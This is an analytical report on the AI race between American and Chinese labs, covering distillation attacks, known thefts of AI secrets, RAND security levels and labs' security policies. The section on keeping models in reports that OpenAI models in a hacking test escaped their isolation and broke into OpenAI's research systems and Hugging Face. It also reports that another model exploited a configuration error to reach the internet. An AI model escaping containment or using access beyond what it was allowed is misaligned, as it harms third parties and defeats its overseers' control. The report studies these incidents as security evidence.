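On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence showed new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the drop was in reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer. Anthropic did not say that the collection of ordinary answers had fallen as much.

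OpenAI followed in November. In its internal tests, simulated attackers recovered the reasoning behind earlier answers in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These tests don't measure how much real distillers still collect.

The change makes a natural experiment, because it removes much of the followers' supply of American reasoning while leaving their chips, staff and methods as they were. If they depended on that supply, they should fall further behind. The size of the slip would measure what copying had been worth. With effective compute at the frontier growing about fifteenfold a year, losing an advantage equivalent to k times the compute should cost a follower

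12 × ln(k) / ln(15) months

If copying was worth a doubling of effective compute, losing it should add three months to the lag. Losing a threefold gain should add about five months, and losing a tenfold gain ten. A Chinese lab that is now seven months behind would then be 10, 12 or 17 months behind. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of these labs' strategy, the increase should be towards the upper end of that range.

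There is no sign yet that the tighter defences have set Chinese labs back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was only 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. But Moonshot probably collected most of its training data before the defences tightened, and every lab can keep using answers it has already saved. If training a new model takes about three months, the first models trained mostly without new reasoning from American models could appear from January 2027. The saved answers will also lose value as newer models overtake the ones that produced them, so an effect should be easier to see by mid-2027. One release won't be enough to show it, because Chinese lags have mostly varied between four and eight months since early 2025, and a three-month slip could be ordinary variation.

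A steady lag would be harder to interpret than a growing one, because the followers might never have needed the copied text or might still have enough of it. If the number of exchanges with Alibaba fell by the same 90 to 99%, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain over three months, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to train its 32-billion-weight student. Each extra example also tends to help less than the last. If every tenfold increase in examples brings the same improvement, a 90% cut removes only one such improvement.

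Trailing labs can also switch to copying a different model. Zhipu AI gave up on copying Claude Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards and turned to models it considered less protected. Martindale notes that the trade in other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct collection of its answers, and Chinese labs can now generate much of their training text with strong models of their own.

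A growing lag might also have another cause, such as faster progress at the American labs. Comparing the accused companies with other followers would help to distinguish that from copying. None of the disclosures accuses Amazon, whose open model Ergo also trails the frontier. If Amazon's next models fall behind as much as Moonshot's and Alibaba's, the leaders have probably sped up. If only the accused labs fall further behind, copying is the more likely explanation, especially if they lose the most ground on long reasoning tasks, where OpenAI found that the hidden text helped.

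## What do known thefts and leaks show?

Distillation gives a rival only what a model's customers can see. Weights, training code and experiment records stay inside the company unless somebody steals, leaks or accidentally publishes them. At least eight such incidents since 2022 are publicly known. The leak of Meta's LLaMA clearly helped other developers, but there is no public evidence that any of the eight helped a rival lab gain on the leaders.

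| Company and date | What got out | How | Time before discovery | Known gain to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on AI chips and data-centre software | An employee | 19 months | None |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | An outside hacker | Not public | None |
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | An anonymous post | None, since the leak was public | Large, for open developers |
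| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of one model | A customer's employee | Days | Small |
| xAI, summer 2025 | Allegedly its whole code base | A departing engineer | Weeks | None shown |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | A packaging mistake | Hours | Some, for makers of coding tools |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Files of a supplier to several labs | Outside hackers | Not public | None |
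| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A supplier's access | Up to two weeks | None |

### Weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta had already published a paper on how it trained the models, so the leak supplied the one part Meta had held back. In an essay on security at AI labs, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish write that the leak set off a wave of innovation in open models. Within two weeks programmers had a version running on laptops. That May a Google engineer warned in an internal memo, which also leaked, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open developers.

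The LLaMA leak did not bring anyone to the frontier. By the 6 × N × D formula, the largest LLaMA took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a thirtieth of what GPT-4 took, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the leak. People who could not afford to train a model of LLaMA's size gained a lot, but OpenAI and Google could already build better ones.

A 70-billion-weight model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024. According to Volkov and colleagues, Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described it as an old model built on Meta's Llama 2 and proposed that the person who posted it credit Mistral. His response suggests that Mistral did not consider the model very valuable.

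Both developers had shared their weights with outsiders before the leaks, so neither case shows an attacker obtaining weights that a lab had kept to itself. None of the eight incidents involved the weights of a leading closed model.

Such a theft would help a follower for a limited time. A Chinese lab seven months behind would have the leader's current model immediately. It could also train its own models on that model's full reasoning and token probabilities, which customers can't see. But the lab couldn't learn from the weights how to build the next model, so much of the gap would probably reopen as the leader developed new models, unless the lab stole again.

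### Code and methods

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a start-up in Shanghai called Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a company document that described Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

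Google discovered these uploads 19 months after they began. In early December 2023 it noticed a newer batch, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his earlier activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads.

The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems for other companies' chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The indictment lists no model weights, training data or training recipes among the secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called the files "key AI code" and thought they were probably only a small part of what was being stolen. The files might have helped a rival use its chips more efficiently or design new ones, but they did not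 explain how to get past the data wall.

At the trial, prosecutors argued that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google over ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers replied that he had never used, shared or tried to sell them. They also argued that Google had not really kept them secret, because more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. According to the indictment, access was limited to people whose jobs required it.

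In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that he said the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

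Ding's theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates (VOA, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). Ding's case supports Aschenbrenner's view that an insider could take a great deal without anyone noticing, but there is no sign that a Chinese AI lab received anything he took.

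The intrusion at OpenAI came closer to the loss Aschenbrenner feared. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous sources in a New York Times report, which Malaysia's The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

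A staff forum is a likely place to find a secret method, since some of the most valuable ones take only a few sentences to explain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which discussions the hacker copied or whether anyone else saw them. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. They told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, partly because the hacker had taken no customer information, and the breach became public 15 months later.

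After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. According to xAI, Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company stock, and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). A judge issued a restraining order in September. Li is accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base" (Bloomberg Law, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe*, 2025).

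xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost twice. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct only by former xAI employees, eight of whom had left for OpenAI at around the same time. She dismissed the amended complaint in June without leave to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and that otherwise any employer who asked such a question could face a lawsuit.

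Lin ruled on what xAI had alleged, so no trial tested whether any of xAI's code or methods reached OpenAI. OpenAI was well ahead at the time and probably had less to learn from xAI than xAI had from it, but it could still have benefited from a trick its own researchers had missed.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of readable source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming agent, and blamed human error. Copies spread within hours. Readers could see how the program instructs the model and manages long tasks, along with features that Anthropic had not yet released, but not the model's weights or how Anthropic had trained it.

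Every competitor could study this code, but OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line programming agents, so they presumably did not regard such code as their main advantage. Anthropic still led in software engineering in September, which fits the view that most of its strength in programming comes from the model.

### Data and restricted models

Mercor, which supplies expert work to several leading labs, confirmed a breach on the same day as the Claude Code accident. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect to AI models. A hacking group claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor.

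A rival would probably find the labs' instructions and marking schemes more useful than the finished answers, because they would show which skills each lab was training and how it judged good work. Greenblatt considers this knowledge more important than the number of tasks a lab can buy. It isn't public how much of this material the attackers took, or whether any AI company obtained it.

Outsiders have also used a model that was not on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it, through access that belonged to one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the group had reached its own systems.

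These people could ask the model questions but not copy its weights. A rival with the same access could still have started distilling a model that was not on sale.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Most of these incidents became public because someone did something a competent spy would avoid. Whoever leaked LLaMA posted it on a public message board. Ding advertised his company at a conference while he still worked for Google. The OpenAI intrusion might have stayed secret if two people had not talked to a reporter. A thief who copies a method and tells nobody leaves the original in place, so the victim would not notice anything missing.

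Companies may also keep quiet about thefts they do find, as OpenAI did for over a year. Stolen methods are harder to recognise than stolen weights. If a rival starts using a better data filter, outsiders will usually assume its own researchers thought of it.

None of the eight incidents points clearly to a foreign intelligence service. That would be weak evidence of safety even if agencies had succeeded several times. Suppose that each successful theft has a 5% chance of becoming public within a few years. After n independent thefts, the chance that the public has heard of none is

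0.95ⁿ

If each theft has a 5% chance of being exposed, the chance that none has been is 60% after ten thefts and 0.6% after a hundred. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, it is still 37% after a hundred. The 5% and 1% are invented, but they show that a lack of public reports is weak evidence against a handful of successful thefts. It is even weaker evidence against a single hidden connection that copies new files every night, since that is only one secret to keep, however many files are copied.

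### Is China already getting everything?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who favours open-source AI, wrote in a passage quoted by Aschenbrenner that American labs "are fully penetrated" and that China gets "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He called this "my own assumption" and named no theft. He argued that the labs would be trivially easy to penetrate, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops.

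Aschenbrenner also listed hacks that governments have carried out elsewhere, including breaking into iPhones with only a phone number, modifying Google's source code, and taking 22 million security clearance files from the US government. An agency that could do these things could very likely have got into an AI lab in 2024. But he wrote that the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He also forecast that the key breakthroughs would leak within two years, which would be odd if China already had all the labs' latest work.

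The size of China's lag does not show whether its labs have relied on stolen research. Chinese labs have mostly trailed by four to eight months. At the frontier's recent pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips would be ten months behind even if it knew all the leader's methods, so China's lag is compatible with full access to American research. It is also compatible with rediscovery, hiring, published papers and distillation, all of which certainly happen.

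The timing of particular advances is more informative, because a company that received a lab's files every night would learn of a method long before the product came out. When Andreessen made his claim in March 2024, OpenAI had probably been working on an early form of o1 for some months. DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and by then someone reading OpenAI's files would have had about a year to copy the method. Access to OpenAI's experiments might also have spared DeepSeek its failed attempts at tree search and step-by-step scoring.

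When DeepSeek published R1, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said that it had "independently found" some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew OpenAI's method, and people like him are best placed to notice an unpublished trick in a Chinese paper, though he could not have known everything DeepSeek had seen. DeepSeek had also published its algorithm and several earlier models before o1 came out, so outsiders can follow much of its progress. A method taken whole from another company would be less likely to leave such a record.

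The distillation campaigns suggest that the Chinese labs had not stolen Claude's weights. A lab with the weights and enough chips to run them could generate as many answers as it liked, with the full reasoning, and Anthropic could not block it. The Chinese labs instead sent Claude millions of requests. Zhipu AI would also have had less need to use Claude to write tasks and filter data if it had a copy of an American lab's tasks and filters.

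This is weaker evidence about methods, because a lab that knows how to train a reasoning model may still find it cheaper to copy another model's answers than to run all the reinforcement learning itself. The American agencies' advisory on distillation is relevant to both. The NSA and FBI, which presumably know more about Chinese espionage than anyone else outside China, called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They would have had little reason to do so if they believed the companies were receiving American research and code every night. They could be hiding what they know to protect their sources, but then the advisory is no evidence for Andreessen's claim either.

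Chinese intelligence might also hold stolen research without giving it to the labs. Sharing it with several private companies would risk exposing the source, and some of those companies publish their methods in detail. DeepSeek was little known outside the field in 2024, so it would not have been an obvious recipient. The behaviour of Chinese labs can therefore be evidence that they aren't using a steady supply of stolen research, but not that Chinese intelligence has none. Stolen research could narrow the gap between models only if the labs used it.

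Occasional theft fits the evidence much better than total penetration. A Chinese lab could have received a few useful methods from an intelligence agency or a dishonest employee and still have had to discover, buy or distil most of what it needed. Nothing public confirms that this happened by June 2026, when the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast ended. But if it did, the models Chinese labs have released would probably look much as they do now.

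## How well do frontier labs protect their weights and methods?

Two RAND reports describe the defences a lab needs to stop different kinds of thieves, with one five-step scale for weights and another for methods. The labs' own statements suggest that the best-protected labs can keep their weights from criminals, but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. The labs have published much less about how they protect their methods, which matter more than weights in determining whether secrecy drives labs apart.

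### RAND's two scales

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for the weights scale, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It focused on weights because they are the result of all a lab's spending on chips, data and research, and because a file of several terabytes is easier to guard than an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built the scale for methods in 2026. Both scales use the same five classes of attacker.

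| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of the defences for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion alarms on key computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies, dishonest employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal access lists; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour |
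| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Networks with no outside connection; shielded rooms; limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site |

A lab can meet a security level and still lose its secrets. A lab at level 4 would probably stop most routine state operations, but the most capable countries can each run more than 100 of these a year. If a lab stopped nine in ten attempts, there would still be about a 65% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. RAND says only that a lab at level 5 could plausibly claim to stop most attacks.

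Level 3 covers both outside criminals and the lab's own staff. A dishonest senior researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access to the secrets. RAND groups the two threats because defending against either costs about the same.

The defences for methods build on those for weights, partly because anyone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might still aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on methods if it thinks thieves mostly want the weights. That might be sensible for preventing misuse of a dangerous model, but it would do little to preserve a lead over other labs, because such a lead depends more on methods.

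### Why methods are harder to protect

The larger a file is, the longer it takes to steal. If a lab allowed no more than one megabyte a second to leave its servers, a two-terabyte file of weights would take 23 days to copy, which would give the lab time to notice. Training code of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would take two seconds, and a 500-word description of the main idea would take a few thousandths of a second.

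A lab can also keep weights in one place. RAND's level 2 for weights already forbids copies on laptops, and at level 3 staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. Researchers can't work on a method this way, because they have to read the code, change it and discuss the results.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues developed their scale at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. They judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each kind of attack, and whether the proposed defences would stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared them:

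gap = attacker's ability − strength of the defence

A large positive gap meant a level was too weak, and a large negative gap meant it was stricter than necessary. The researchers adjusted the levels accordingly, then asked the experts and people from the Frontier Model Forum for corrections.

The final list has 44 kinds of attack, 38 of which RAND had already identified as threats to weights. The six additions are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets. Most of these six would be useless for stealing a file of several terabytes, but an attacker may be able to steal an idea just by glimpsing a whiteboard.

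The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and open-source software that has been tampered with. These attacks succeed mainly because the victim made a mistake. Inside a lab, a coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may also reveal a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

Since labs can't lock methods in one place, RAND's main defence is to divide them up so that few people know them all. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may see what, and level 4 separates the groups with encryption. At level 5 nobody may work in two of the most secret groups. That would severely restrict AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

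A company could probably reach level 3 and still operate like a normal company. Levels 4 and 5 may require government help with vetting staff, checking where hardware comes from, and building shielded facilities. Some of this takes years, so a lab that expects to need level 5 in 2029 would have to start well before then.

These levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has tested them by attacking a lab that meets them. The experts disagreed about physical security. Most of those from intelligence considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that such rooms were worth the money.

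AI has probably also made the levels out of date. RAND measures attackers by their staff and budgets, and the workshop took place before the large gains in AI hacking ability in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now gives two of its GPT-6.2 models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". One person with $10,000 and a model of that kind may be able to do some of what RAND expected from ten professionals with $1 million. A lab that met level 3 in 2025 might no longer stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that they currently have an advantage, though perhaps a brief one.

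### What the labs claim

Most of what is public about the labs' security comes from the labs themselves.

| Lab | Standard it has set itself | Does it cover methods? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, against most attackers without state backing, but not sophisticated insiders | Partly | Yearly review of whether it follows its procedures |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two general business standards | Not named | Audits against those two standards |
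| Google DeepMind | RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do | No | No published test |
| Meta | Limited access and protection against theft, with no RAND level | No | No published test |
| xAI | Protection against "motivated" attackers without state backing | Possibly | No published test |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu AI | No known commitment to a RAND level | No | Not applicable to weights they have released |

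Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was the first framework published by a lab to tie its security to how dangerous its models are. Anthropic has applied the policy's ASL-3 standard to its most capable models since May 2025. Eight days before first applying it, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 does not have to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. RAND's level 3 covers insiders with access to sensitive material, so ASL-3 is weaker despite the matching number.

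In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. It planned to require several people to approve access to weights, plant fake weights to catch intruders, and sweep offices for listening devices. It also planned to protect its methods by restricting which employees can see training techniques and sending alerts when someone opens valuable research. Few other labs have published anything this specific about protecting methods, but Anthropic has not shown how strictly it enforces these controls.

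Anthropic weakened its long-term commitments in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy used to require protection against state attackers once models became capable enough. RAND's level 4 is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not provide the necessary protections, arguing that pausing would put it behind less careful companies. It kept ASL-3 and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor with better protection at a similar cost. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development as a common feature of such policies in 2025, so other labs may drop theirs too.

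Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In October 2026 it reported a working prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, and added goals to the roadmap for the physical security of its data centres. The prototype is more useful for detecting tampering than theft. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of the roadmap but gives the full version to every full-time employee. That helps staff hold the company to its goals, but lets any dishonest employee read where the defences are still weak.

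OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does not specify a RAND security level. OpenAI encrypts its weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve access. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. The framework lists weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. It does not list training methods, but the screening and monitoring presumably help protect them too.

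OpenAI has had outside audits, but they don't show whether it could stop an intelligence agency with $10 million to spend. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has an organised process for finding and managing security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant checks that the company's controls worked as described over several months. Thousands of ordinary software companies pass both.

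Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than the others. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends that all frontier developers apply level 2 to models that could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, level 3 to models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 to models that could automate it. These recommendations cover only weights, and Google has not published evidence that it meets them.

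In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect high-risk models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves it a lot of discretion. In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its "critical model information". That same month, it accused a departing engineer of taking its whole code base.

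The main Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so only their unreleased models, data and methods need protecting. DeepSeek seems to have been very strict about some things and careless about others. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that one of its databases, containing chat records and secret keys, was open to anyone on the internet. Two months later The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. RAND expects travel restrictions at level 4, but leaving a database open fails level 1.

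The December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek a D. These grades cover safety practices in general and rely on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a lab could get a good grade and still be easy to break into.

### Keeping models in

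OpenAI designed its strictest recent measures to stop its own models from escaping. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models at each stage from training to release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of the test environment. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.

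Some of these measures also make theft harder. If a training computer can't reach the internet, an intruder can't use that connection to send out weights or code. But RAND's level 4 for methods goes further and requires all work on secret methods to take place on networks with no outside connection. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, can use a model with internet access once it has passed the tests for internal use.

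The incident that led to these measures is better evidence about OpenAI's security than its framework is. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged this. If its models could get into research systems from a test environment, an intruder with a similar model and some access to the company's systems might be able to do the same.

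California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The case is about containing models, not theft, but if the allegations are true, a company that missed hundreds of its own agents attacking another company might also fail to notice a careful thief.

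OpenAI has tightened its monitoring since July, but its isolation failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitors caught it, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are escape-proof.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate security at frontier labs, but their rules concentrate on weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers have to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so the law might not require a lab to tell anyone that a foreign government had stolen its best model.

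Companies can choose to sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least outsiders without state backing and its own staff. This standard is close to RAND's level 3. The company must also protect unreleased weights, control the software through which staff use them, guard against insiders, and test its defences. OpenAI's list of security measures follows these headings almost word for word. Signatories must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's security chapter. Meta refused, though the AI Act still requires it to protect its most capable models adequately.

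Neither set of rules sets a standard for protecting training methods. Lawmakers are mainly worried about public safety, and a stolen model can help someone attack a power grid, while a leaked training method mostly hurts the company that invented it. So labs decide for themselves how well to guard the methods that could keep them ahead.

Both leading labs want stronger security rules. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy that would count any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is harmed. OpenAI has asked governments to set security requirements for frontier developers. Both companies would benefit if their competitors had to bear the same security costs.

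### Is security worth the cost?

Aschenbrenner argues for accepting these drawbacks by comparing a lab's interests with its country's. He supposes that strong security slows research by 10%. A single lab might refuse to slow down, since a less careful rival would overtake it. But in his view, the United States would be much better off with slower research that stayed in the country than with full-speed research that China stole immediately.

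His comparison depends on how long security can keep a lab's methods from rivals. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months a year to a rival that does its own research at full speed. Suppose that better security lengthens the time before rivals get the lab's methods from 4 months to 12. The lab makes a one-time gain of eight months, which offsets the slowdown for nearly seven years. But if rivals would rediscover the methods after six months anyway, the gain is only two months, which the slowdown cancels in 20 months. OpenAI's rivals matched o1 within about four months of its release, which suggests that the smaller gain is often more realistic for methods that a product reveals.

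The 10% is Aschenbrenner's guess. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the size of the slowdown, but they think levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, level 3 imposes noticeable constraints, and levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates. Their experts mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and necessary against powerful attackers, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Level 5 could affect hiring more than daily work, since few researchers would accept travel bans and on-site living quarters if a competitor offered the same salary without either.

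Some people think even level 4 will be too weak. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will require, proposes defences against all but the most sophisticated state attacks for early transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world economy. A commenter on the essay replies that states would make such a model a top-priority target, so a lab would need to stop their best operations too. The commenter would introduce extreme security once AI starts to speed up research substantially. But Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says level 5 is not currently possible.

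Recent delays give some idea of how much progress labs give up to improve security. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for at least six weeks to improve safety and security. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes this as a delay to training. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to develop new protections, and that Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. At the frontier's recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index, nearly as much as the 2 points that separated OpenAI and Anthropic in September. The delay is not only for protecting secrets, since Anthropic is largely trying to prevent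 its models from hacking without permission.

### Who may know

Secrecy can also keep information from people who check whether a lab's models are safe. An outside evaluator may need to know how a lab trained a model, or what an unreleased model can do, and a lab has commercial reasons to hide both. Each evaluator who receives this information is another target for thieves, as data suppliers have been.

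OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate these concerns. OpenAI said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI's stated objection was to the way Korbak communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

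OpenAI has not published what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have helped a competitor. Both accounts could be partly right, since the same detail about training may be both a trade secret and something an evaluator needs to know. Aschenbrenner's own dismissal involved a similar dispute. He has said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had shared a document on safety and security with three outside researchers, and he considered it harmless.

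A lab can protect its secrets and still let employees raise concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both whistleblower protection and sharing research only with those who need it at level 2. SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not give staff the same protection when they talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

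Another objection is that security could speed up a race between labs. If methods stay private for longer, being first is worth more, so labs have more reason to hurry and neglect safety. Theory gives this objection mixed support. In a 2013 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's progress. Secrecy about a lab's progress could therefore make a race safer, even if secrecy about its methods makes being first more valuable.

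Aschenbrenner argued that a secure lead would give the leading country time to make AI safe, whereas a close race would leave no room for caution. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks even though OpenAI's best public model had scored slightly higher than its own in September. This is slight evidence that labs can slow down without a clear lead.

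## Is a lead growing in models the public cannot see?

A lab can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. If the model speeds up that research, the lab finishes the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the research again. There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much stronger models than the ones they sell. It is less clear whether either is getting further ahead of its rivals.

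### How a lead could feed on itself

An unreleased model can help researchers find new methods by writing code for experiments, running them and suggesting what to try next. It can also make training data, such as worked solutions to hard problems, new tasks for reinforcement learning and scores for another model's attempts.

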